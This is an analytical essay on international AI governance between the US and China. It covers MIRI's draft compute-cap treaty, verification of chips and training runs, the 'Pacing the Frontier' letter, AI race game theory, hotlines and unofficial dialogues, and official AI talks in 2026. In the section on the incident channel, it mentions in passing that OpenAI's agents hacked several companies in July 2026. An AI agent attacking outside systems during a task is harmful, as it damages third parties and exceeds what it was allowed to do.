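Proposals for a binding limit have become much more detailed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, and noted that few people had tried to write one. Two years later, Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty with commentary on each article. MIRI, a Berkeley nonprofit, began as a technical research group. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes its turn towards policy and communications from 2023.

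MIRI's draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while leaving people free to use existing AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country and be the first members of its Executive Council, which would make its main decisions by consensus. Either country could veto decisions by the coalition's technical staff. The council would approve surprise inspections, so negotiators would have to ensure that neither country could block an inspection of its own sites.

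The main limit is on the computation developers use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Developers could train models with up to 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need approval and monitoring, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Anything above 10²⁴ would be illegal. Further training of existing models would have a lower ceiling of 10²³. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the maximum.

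To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The draft's figures show why the cut-off is so low. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Running nonstop at full speed, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily, but not the main prohibition.

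That protection would weaken if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that once required 10²⁴ FLOP would need one twenty-seventh as much after three years, and the same 16 chips could train it in 27 days. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven.

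The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware, which is probably its most controversial feature. Governments would prohibit work on better general-purpose training methods but allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the prohibited research. Inspectors would interview them, protect whistleblowers and check permitted training runs for new methods.

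A suspected breach would go first to a process for resolving disputes. If that failed, members could use diplomacy and economic sanctions, and eventually act to disrupt the project. They would also refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement.

The last step resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect under MAIM. David Abecassis, who complained that MAIM lacked clear red lines, co-wrote the MIRI draft, which sets such lines through numerical limits. The draft still has no safe way to punish the United States or China, its two most important members. Sanctions or a raid might stop a small state, but an attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war. If either country broke the agreement, the main penalty would be that the other resumed racing, as in the calculation above.

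Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The agreement would mean giving up useful AI, end the American lead, impose losses on industry and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that an uncontrolled race would be worse, because the winner might be a company run by a handful of people. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10%, as Scher and colleagues say many experts do, might accept these drawbacks, while someone who puts it at 0.1% would probably support a much narrower agreement, such as a ban on a few dangerous uses.

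### How well anyone could check

Verification involves finding the chips, learning what they are doing and watching for forbidden research. Researchers have made uneven progress on these tasks.

Finding chips relies mostly on methods that governments already use, such as sales records, intelligence, whistleblowers and measurements of electricity use. Newly made chips are easier to track because so few companies can produce them. Older chips are harder to track, as the wide range of estimates for chip smuggling into China shows. Someone with 10,000 H100s in a hidden building could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours at full speed.

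It is harder to tell what a known chip is doing. Inspectors would need to distinguish training a model from inference, or running a finished model to answer users. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues wanted tamper-resistant devices on the chips to do this, but the devices still needed developing. Remote attestation, in which hardware reports what it is running to a distant inspector, was at an early stage, and they thought owners could probably get around it. They expected inspectors to need continuing physical access at first. A government might refuse that at a data centre that also handles military work.

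Checking on researchers depends the most on human judgement. An interview may reveal that a scientist is hiding something, but it cannot show that nobody in the country is working on a banned method.

Scher and colleagues still think their agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when they wrote. Their argument depends on frontier training needing thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and they warn that new methods or secret state facilities could end this advantage. By July 2026, several of the companies' chief scientists had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter saying that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress across the frontier.

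Funders can pay for useful tests without waiting for a treaty. Brundage and Werner suggest learning from the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in 1988. An AI version could use older chips in a third country. An American team would try to disguise a training run as ordinary use while Chinese engineers tried to detect it, and then they would swap roles. The detection rate would give negotiators a measured value for *q*. A low rate would also be useful to know, because a country gets the worst outcome in either table if it keeps an agreement while its rival secretly breaks it.

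### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) showed that support for preparing limits had spread well beyond groups such as MIRI. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

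OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. According to figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff signed it. These percentages are rough because they use LinkedIn's employee counts, and employees who didn't sign don't necessarily disagree with the letter.

The letter's broad wording attracted signatories who did not share a plan and would probably disagree about any actual treaty. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. Micah Carroll of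 OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. From outside the companies, MIRI's Nate Soares complained that the letter was "softpedaling" a danger that could destroy civilisation.

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* also names them as supporters. Encode lists the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among its donors. It accepts gifts from ordinary employees of frontier AI companies but refuses money from their executives and from corporations.

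Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025), published 17 months before the letter, records a $250,000 grant for general support. The grant helped sustain one of the organisers but was not earmarked for this campaign. As with Carnegie's early work on Soviet weapons, general support can leave a group ready for an opportunity the donor did not foresee. To claim credit for the letter, a donor would still have to show that Encode could not have helped without that money.

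### Chips for safety, and two unwilling governments

Washington could try to bring Beijing into an agreement through a "chips for safety" deal, relaxing its controls on advanced AI chips in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) says the United States should reject any such deal. He also calls a grand bargain that broadly eased AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable". Singer studies China at the Carnegie Endowment and organises Track 2 dialogues, so he is not opposed to talking.

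Singer gives few reasons, but his account of the 2024 talks in Geneva suggests one. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. If Beijing can get chips in exchange for safety promises, it has a reason to withhold cooperation until it is offered them. Singer also reports that China has begun to invest more in safety, and that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Washington could end up trading chips for work that Chinese researchers would have done anyway. And the chips would keep working after China broke a promise, so a bad deal would leave China with more powerful AI and the United States with little in return.

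These objections are strong against trading chips for promises but weaker against a deal in which the chips stay in monitored buildings and inspectors can see how they are used, which is closer to what MIRI proposes. Brundage and Werner add that export controls only delay China in getting very powerful AI. If so, American concessions will be worth less to Beijing later, so Washington should bargain now. Singer would prefer to begin with narrow talks on how to test models for extreme risks. Those talks are easier to start, but they would not limit what either country builds.

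The two governments' attitudes are a bigger obstacle than the design of a deal. Trump wants his country to dominate AI, although his government has been willing to delay individual products. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its capabilities. But restricting access to a finished model is very different from agreeing not to train the next one. Beijing has shown no more interest in slowing down since its delegation dismissed American worries in Geneva, and a limit proposed by the leading country could look like a way to preserve its lead.

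### Preparing before governments are willing

Supporters of binding limits mostly accept that neither government would agree to them now. Mowshowitz argues that unless someone lays the groundwork, governments will either fail to coordinate when they need to or have to use much worse methods. MIRI's draft includes a staged plan that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures and adds stricter limits as political support grows. Scher and colleagues say arms control has usually developed this way.

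Nunn–Lugar gives this argument some support, since senators could act quickly in 1991 partly because experts had already worked out a plan. It also shows how much depends on events. The value of preparation is roughly proportional to the chance that governments will eventually want to use it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that both governments will want binding limits within five years, and that preparation raises the chance of a workable agreement in that case from 20% to 50%. Preparation adds three percentage points to the overall chance of an agreement. If the chance that both will want limits is only 1%, it adds 0.3 points, and a funder might do better to spend the money persuading officials.

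Preparation also goes out of date. If training methods keep improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a limit that was safe in 2025 would, by 2028, allow models that would have needed 27 times as much computation in 2025. A treaty text that nobody had updated would be little use by then. Funders who accept the case for groundwork should expect to support a team for years to revise the limits, repeat the inspection tests and explain the results to new officials in both capitals.

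## Does more communication lower the risk of escalation?

Funders of dialogues and crisis channels assume that rivals who talk more are less likely to harm each other. The case for a treaty also requires this to be at least partly true, because governments have to negotiate before inspections can begin. But theorists have described situations in which talking achieves nothing, and others in which learning more about a rival makes a race more dangerous. The historical evidence that communication helps is also weaker than the popularity of hotlines suggests.

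### Why rivals may not believe the truth

Both sides lose lives and resources in a war, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer was that each government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has an incentive to misrepresent them.

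Suppose States A and B both claim a territory worth 100 points, and each would lose 10 points by fighting, whoever won. If B is weak, it would win a war 40% of the time, so war would be worth 30 points to B and 50 to A. If B is strong, it would win 60% of the time, so war would be worth 50 points to B and 30 to A. B knows how strong it is. A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is weak.

A could offer B half the territory, which B would accept whether it is weak or strong. Or A could offer only 30 points and keep 70, which a weak B would accept but a strong B would fight. The tougher offer is worth 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 points to A on average, compared with 50 for the generous one. So A makes the tougher offer, despite the 30% chance of war.

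A strong B could try to prevent this war by telling A that it is strong. But a weak B would gain 20 points if A believed the same claim, so A has no reason to believe it from either. Game theorists call this cheap talk, meaning a message that doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything.

To convince A of its strength, a strong B has to do something that a weak B could not or would not do, such as mobilise troops or reveal a weapon. That may have other drawbacks. Fearon gives the example of Japan before its 1904 war with Russia. Russian leaders underestimated Japanese forces, but showing them why they were wrong would have given away military advantages Japan was counting on. AI creates similar problems. For example, a government that proved it could break into a rival's power grid would also show the rival which weaknesses to fix.

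Talk alone is more useful when the sender has little reason to lie. If a drone boat malfunctions near a foreign warship, its owner usually wants the other navy to know that nobody ordered an attack. But a government that had ordered an attack might also call it an accident. The foreign captain has more reason to believe this explanation if the owner also withdraws its other boats, which an attacker would not want to do.

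Fearon also described wars that better information would not prevent. A country that expects its rival to become much stronger may prefer to fight now, because the rival cannot guarantee that it won't exploit its strength later. If Chinese leaders feared that an American AI project would soon leave them defenceless, an honest American progress report could confirm their fears. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect sabotage in this situation. Communication would help only if it led to limits that both governments could check.

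### When knowing more about a rival makes a race worse

Fearon was writing about war, but information also affects AI races. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. In the model, the danger can increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own.

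In the model, each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A team gets 1 point if it wins safely and nothing if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a measure of how much it minds losing.

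Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5, so a rival's safe victory is worth 0.5 to the loser. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

If both teams know everything and the leader is ahead by 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2. The follower then expects 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 from letting the leader win. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.1, which would be worth no more. If the leader chose 0.4 instead, the follower could win with a safety level of nearly 0.3, which is better than the 0.2 it would get from losing. Any safety level above 0.2 would give the follower a reason to overtake, so the leader stays at 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.25 the chance is 50%, and with a lead of 0.5 or more the leader can be completely safe.

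If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety and each expects 0.75 points. A team that cut its safety level to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 59.5%, but its expected score would fall to about 0.74 because the added risk of disaster would outweigh its better odds of winning.

In the third case, each team knows only its own capability. A team at 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6, while a team at 0.3 chooses 0.2, because the weaker team has to take more risks to have a chance of winning. The table shows the average chance of disaster in all three cases, and the same averages when capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead.

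| What each team knows | Capabilities from 0 to 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 19% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 23% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing, but governments already know how far their own AI projects have come, and dialogue can't change that. Sharing information moves governments from the middle row of the table to the bottom row, which lowers the danger in one column and raises it in the other.

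When capabilities range only from 0 to 1, teams that know only their own capability take large risks because they fear a stronger rival. Information helps because some leading teams learn that they are far enough ahead to be careful. When the range is wider, a strong team is already careful. Information then does more harm, because two strong teams may discover they are almost level and cut their precautions to win.

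Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that revealing capabilities can raise or lower the risk, depending on the kind of race. A funder therefore cannot assume that either openness or secrecy about capabilities is good.

The model also suggests that what each side would do with victory is a better subject for dialogues than who is ahead. With a lead of 0.1, reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the leader's safety level, from 0.2 to 0.4. At an enmity of 0.1, the leader can be completely safe. Talks that make each side less afraid of the other winning could therefore reduce the danger even in a close race. But it is hard to reduce that fear by talking, since a government that planned to dominate its rival would also promise not to.

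These numbers come from a very simple model in which the teams choose once and cannot negotiate, and safety always slows them down. But information has had mixed effects in at least one real case too. When American officials learned in 1961 that the missile gap was in their favour, they had less reason to panic. They then publicly announced their superiority, and some historians think the humiliation contributed to Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba the next year.

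### What hotlines have done

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had no quick way to reach each other. Soviet embassy staff in Washington gave their telegrams to a Western Union messenger and hoped he would not stop on the way. Khrushchev sent one reply over Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels were too slow. A direct link between the two capitals opened in August 1963. It carried typed messages, not telephone calls, because officials thought live conversation and translation would produce more mistakes.

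Founders Pledge looked for evidence that hotlines reduce the risk of catastrophe and found little. There is no official public list of when leaders used the Moscow hotline, so researchers have to rely on declassified documents, which may not be typical.

The best evidence comes from the Six-Day War of 1967, because all the hotline messages from that crisis are now public. Founders Pledge classified about 86% of them as crisis management, about 5% as threats and the rest as mixed or unclear. This shows what the leaders tried to do but not what effect the messages had. Scholars disagree even about one tense exchange on 10 June between President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. One thinks it may have prevented a confrontation, while another thinks the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment.

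At other times leaders apparently left hotlines unused. There is no known hotline message from the 1983 scare in which Soviet officials mistook a NATO exercise for possible preparations for an attack. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, and the two governments reportedly did not use their hotline even though Pakistan prepared to retaliate. In one apparent success, Moscow is said to have warned Washington in 1984 about a stray missile that crashed in Finland, but that story seems to come from a British tabloid.

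The United States, China and Russia already have hotlines with each other, so Founders Pledge doubts that donors should spend much on creating new ones. A dedicated AI channel might still help, because existing lines mainly connect leaders and armed forces, and the first people to understand an AI accident might work for a company or a civilian regulator.

The most important use of a hotline would be to limit or end a nuclear war, but nobody has ever tried it. The link might not survive long enough, because its terminals are in capitals that an enemy would probably attack. In an illustrative estimate, Founders Pledge assumes a 1% annual chance of nuclear war and a 20% chance that such a war would escalate and kill a billion people. A sturdier hotline that prevented one in every thousand of those escalations would save an average of 2,000 lives a year.

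That calculation shows a very small effect could matter, but the effect itself is an assumption. More communication might even raise the risk, because leaders may be more careful about starting a war if they doubt they could stop it.

Researchers could get some evidence by running the same imaginary crisis many times and giving only some teams a working hotline. Founders Pledge estimates that a game with 100 to 200 players would cost $25,000 to $50,000. The results would be only a rough guide to how leaders would behave, because players know that nobody will really die. But the experiments could at least show whether a hotline tends to calm people down or give them a new way to threaten each other.

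### Unofficial talks that seem to have worked

Pugwash, a series of conferences for Soviet and Western scientists that began in 1957, has the strongest record among unofficial dialogues. In the early 1960s, American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit the Soviet Union because a secret underground nuclear test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, but Soviet participants objected. Scientists at Pugwash proposed sealed "black box" detectors that could record tremors without inspectors. Founders Pledge reports that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, Glenn Seaborg, credited Pugwash with a breakthrough.

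But the two governments never used the boxes. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground testing legal, so verifying it did not require telling underground tests from earthquakes. The proposal may have kept the negotiations going when they stalled. Leaders had other reasons to sign, including public anger about radioactive fallout and their own fear after the recent Cuban missile crisis.

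Pugwash probably had more influence on the thinking behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Western scientists argued that such defences would encourage a rival to build more missiles to get past them. Matthew Evangelista traced how ideas like this reached Soviet leaders through their own scientists. He also found that Soviet moderates depended on foreign contacts for basic facts about the military balance, which their own armed forces kept from them. This information gave them better arguments at home.

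This is good evidence that Pugwash could reach Soviet leaders, but not that those leaders would have rejected the treaty without Pugwash. Missile defences were expensive and worked poorly, so both governments had their own reasons to limit them. Pugwash members also had an incentive to promote their achievements. The list of treaties associated with the conferences leaves out the meetings that led to nothing, which a funder would need to count to estimate the odds of success.

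Information from a dialogue can also help a government outmanoeuvre a rival. In 1967, Henry Kissinger learned through Pugwash contacts in Prague that Moscow feared closer relations between the United States and China. He later helped to bring about those closer relations as President Nixon's national security adviser. Founders Pledge doubts that Pugwash deserves much credit, because Kissinger might easily have thought of the policy himself.

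The 2020 scare in the South China Sea is closer to what supporters of crisis communication have in mind. According to the former policymaker whom Ruhl interviewed, warnings passed through the dialogues reached the Pentagon, whose leaders then used the official military telephone link to offer reassurance. In this account, Washington learned of the problem through the dialogues, and the official call added a promise from someone with the authority to make it.

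The claim about the dialogues comes from one unnamed person. In 2021, General Milley told the US Senate that intelligence about Chinese fears had prompted his call. Reports from the dialogues might have been part of that intelligence, but the Pentagon might also have learned of the fears without them. No one knows what the Chinese military would have done if Milley had not called. The episode became public because the people involved chose to talk about it, and similar warnings that nobody passed on would probably have stayed unknown.

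Tobias Böhmelt compared many conflicts and estimated that unofficial efforts make official mediation about 1.2 times as effective. He also found that official mediation did better than unofficial mediation on its own, so his results support combining the two rather than replacing official mediation with unofficial efforts.

Selection alone could produce a ratio of 1.2. Suppose unofficial talks have no effect, and mediators settle 60% of easy disputes and 40% of hard ones. If 70% of the disputes with unofficial talks are easy, mediators will settle 54% of them. If only 25% of the other disputes are easy, mediators will settle 45%. The first settlement rate is 1.2 times the second only because organisers chose easier cases. Governments keen to reach a deal may also be more likely to welcome unofficial help, which would raise the ratio too. Most mediated conflicts also have little in common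 with a technology race between two nuclear powers.

Dialogues on AI have so far produced mainly texts and contacts. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue worked on shared definitions and led to a joint statement by Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from China and the West. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants signed a statement proposing "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying themselves without human approval or helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

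Founders Pledge has supported the Brookings dialogue and recommends funding the scientists' meetings. It thinks joint statements can ease the fear that one side is tricking the other into slowing down. A scientist who signs publicly takes some personal risk, which makes the signature a little more convincing than a private assurance, but it does not commit the scientist's government to anything. To show that these meetings reduced the risk of escalation, their supporters would need to find an official who acted differently because of them.

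### Official talks on AI since 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, each government published its own fairly positive account, but they agreed on no joint statement, project or rules. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese team, while the National Security Council and the State Department led the American one. Beijing seems to have viewed the meeting largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, and Washington as a way to discuss particular risks.

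Six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the talks with this agreement. The talks may have helped, but if CNAS is right that the agreement took a year of diplomacy, officials had started work on it before the talks.

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. The White House's account of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and poultry but does not mention AI. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed in an interview that the two countries would discuss how to keep powerful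 models away from non-state groups. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails while competing.

In September, the White House published its official account of Xi's visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and an agreement to set up a channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

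Beijing did not comment immediately, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. It then published its own list of results, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The White House said the two countries had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The difference is minor, but it shows why a funder should compare both governments' texts before treating a point as agreed.

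Washington agreed to the dialogue and the channel, but this did not mean that it wanted limits on AI. Before the September talks, Trump wrote "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and said that China agreed (AP, *Trump hails deep friendship with Xi as China's leader urges 'healthy' competition*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

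On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was describing plans for the coming summit in Shenzhen.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. China's state news agency, Xinhua, was less specific. It reported that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

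Bessent's own wording also varied. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to start the battle. Both require people to be "involved", a requirement that could be met by an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. This is weaker than the human "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed for nuclear weapons.

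The table separates what each government has put on record from what only one official has described.

| Date | Step | Public basis | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First official AI talks, in Geneva | Separate accounts from both governments | Whether anyone changed a policy |
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | A White House announcement of what both leaders affirmed | How either country could check |
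| May 2026 | Plan for a new AI dialogue | Chinese Foreign Ministry; Bessent in an interview | Agenda and participants |
| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | White House fact sheet | What counts as an incident |
| November 2026 | Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's speech before the summit | Whether it took place, and what it covered |
| November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent on television; a more general statement by Xi | Which decisions, and what "involved" means |

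The United States kept up its pressure on China even as communication improved. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said the military agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. The leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

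### What the incident channel still lacks

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that when the White House announced the channel, it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, which leaves a lot to interpretation. If one of the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked in July 2026 had been a Chinese bank, American officials might have called the hack a company's mistake, while Chinese officials might have suspected an attack.

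A low threshold for alerts could cause problems too. Suppose American companies report 200 AI incidents a year, and only two could look like an attack on China. If Washington forwards all 200 to Beijing, Chinese officials may stop reading them carefully. But if it waits until investigators are sure an incident is serious, the warning may arrive after Beijing has decided how to respond.

China will also want a say in the definitions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants both countries to report incidents to each other, but says China would not accept rules that the United States had defined alone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's security centre worries that one country could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. She suggests that they practise on imaginary incidents, together or separately. Such exercises could reveal disagreements about the threshold before a real accident happens.

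Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without them, officials cannot know who needs to receive an alert, how quickly, or what evidence would make it believable. Funders can pay for people to write these scenarios now, and the work does not require access to government secrets.

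To find out later whether the channel works, researchers would need at least a basic record of its use:

- when each side learned of an incident, sent an alert and received an answer
- who answered, and whether that person could reach someone with authority
- what evidence came with the alert, and whether it later turned out to be true
- what the receiving government was planning before the alert, and what it did afterwards

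Governments will not publish all of this, and the plans they made before an alert are especially sensitive. But they could release the number of alerts and the typical response time without revealing the alerts' contents. They could also run regular tests, as operators of the Moscow hotline do. A test shows only that someone answers in quiet times, but people outside the two governments currently can't know even that about the AI channel.

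### False information

Governments can also lie through the channels they use for warnings. Based on Fearon's argument, we might expect a government to exaggerate its AI capabilities when it wants to deter an attack and to hide them when it wants to avoid scrutiny. A participant in a dialogue can repeat either kind of lie in good faith if officials have misled them too.

Exaggeration is especially dangerous in a race. If a Chinese delegate falsely claimed that China would soon have a system for breaking American military codes, the United States might rush to build its own. Missy Cummings, an American expert on autonomous systems, has warned that false impressions of progress in AI could lead other countries to chase the same capabilities at great expense.

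Some participants also attend to collect intelligence. One person told Ruhl that some dialogues were "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other agencies. This may be harmless if the organisers want their message to reach Chinese leaders, since an intelligence report may be the fastest way to get it there. It is harmful if a scientist reveals how to make a model more dangerous, or if intelligence officers use the meeting to influence what foreign experts believe. During the Cold War, the Soviet and East German security services secretly funded parts of the Western peace movement and placed agents in it.

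Organisers can reduce these risks by briefing participants beforehand, asking for evidence when someone makes a surprising claim, and discussing afterwards which claims to doubt. They can also compare notes with other dialogues. If participants in three meetings make a claim in almost the same words, it might be true, or a single ministry might have written it. Founders Pledge says there is little coordination between dialogues, so organisers may not notice the repetition.

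These precautions work better for questions that aren't urgent than in a crisis. Analysts can spend months comparing a claim about Chinese chip production with trade data, but an official who gets a call about an AI cyberattack in progress might have an hour to check the caller's claims.

### When nobody answers

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The two countries had agreed on a link between their presidents four years earlier, but American officials who tried to reach Chinese leaders got no response. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, said it was sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone when difficult issues arose. Two decades later, Kurt Campbell, President Biden's adviser on Asia, complained that hotlines to China had rung "kind of endlessly in empty rooms".

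Officials may stay silent for several reasons. They may not dare to speak until senior leaders have agreed on a position, which could take days, or they may want to show anger. Some Chinese analysts are also said to worry that reliable crisis channels would encourage American forces to take more risks near China, as seat belts might encourage a driver to speed.

Each cause needs a different remedy. If officials lack permission to speak, the governments could agree in advance on a short first reply that commits nobody, such as confirming that a message has arrived and naming a time for the next call. If China is staying silent in protest, better equipment will not help. If China thinks the channel makes it safer for the United States to run patrols, it may want something in return, such as fewer patrols. Founders Pledge therefore recommends finding out why China has not answered before spending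 money on better equipment.

Chinese officers do sometimes take these calls, as they did during the 2020 scare. But they were the ones who feared an attack then, and Milley was calling to reassure them. The Hainan call came after a collision that each side blamed on the other. An AI incident could resemble either case, and officials might be least willing to pick up when their own system had caused the damage and they did not yet know why.

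A funder can make governments less dependent on a single line of communication by supporting contacts at several levels. If dozens of mid-level officials and experts know their counterparts, some may be able to explain a leader's angry speech or pass on a warning when the leaders refuse to speak to each other. But these people cannot make promises for their governments, and in a severe crisis their superiors may order them to stop talking too.

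## Can a measure or a funder be neutral?

Unofficial contacts can help in a crisis only if both governments trust them, which is one reason their supporters call them neutral. People use that word in three senses. A measure is neutral in intention if the people behind it do not want either side to gain an advantage. It is neutral in effect if neither side gains one. It is neutral in appearance if both governments believe that it favours neither side. A grant can easily be neutral in one sense but not the others.

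### Fair intentions and unequal results

Beijing can learn more than Washington from talks between American and Chinese experts on nuclear weapons, even if the organiser wants to favour neither side. David Santoro, whose study of these talks Founders Pledge quotes, found that Chinese participants typically share much less than Americans, partly because China has a smaller arsenal and a policy of deliberate ambiguity.

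One government can hear less than the other in the talks and still gain more. Santoro thinks the United States benefits greatly from them because China publishes so little about its nuclear forces. If the American delegates mostly repeat what their government has already published, they give away almost nothing, while a single new fact from a Chinese delegate may be valuable. A funder should ask what each government learns that it could not have found out elsewhere.

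Talks can also help whichever side gains from delay. Suppose Washington postpones a new restriction on chips during six months of expert talks on AI safety. Chinese companies can buy chips for six more months even if the talks fail. If both countries instead paused training during the talks, the pause would protect whichever was ahead. The side that gains from delay also has a reason to prolong the talks, so an organiser should find out beforehand what each government would postpone during them.

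A measure can be neutral in its effect even if it was not intended to be. The United States shared the idea of permissive action links with the Soviet Union to protect Americans from an accidental launch, but the devices made both countries safer.

Appearance can differ from both. Two American foundations might offer to pay for the same meeting, with the same guests and agenda, but one has only ever funded public health, while the other has given money to security think tanks. Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge warns that Chinese officials may suspect an influence operation when a Western funder with a record of security grants pays for a project. The second foundation's guests might then say less or stay at home, which would make the meeting less useful and perhaps less balanced.

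### Spies and influence operations

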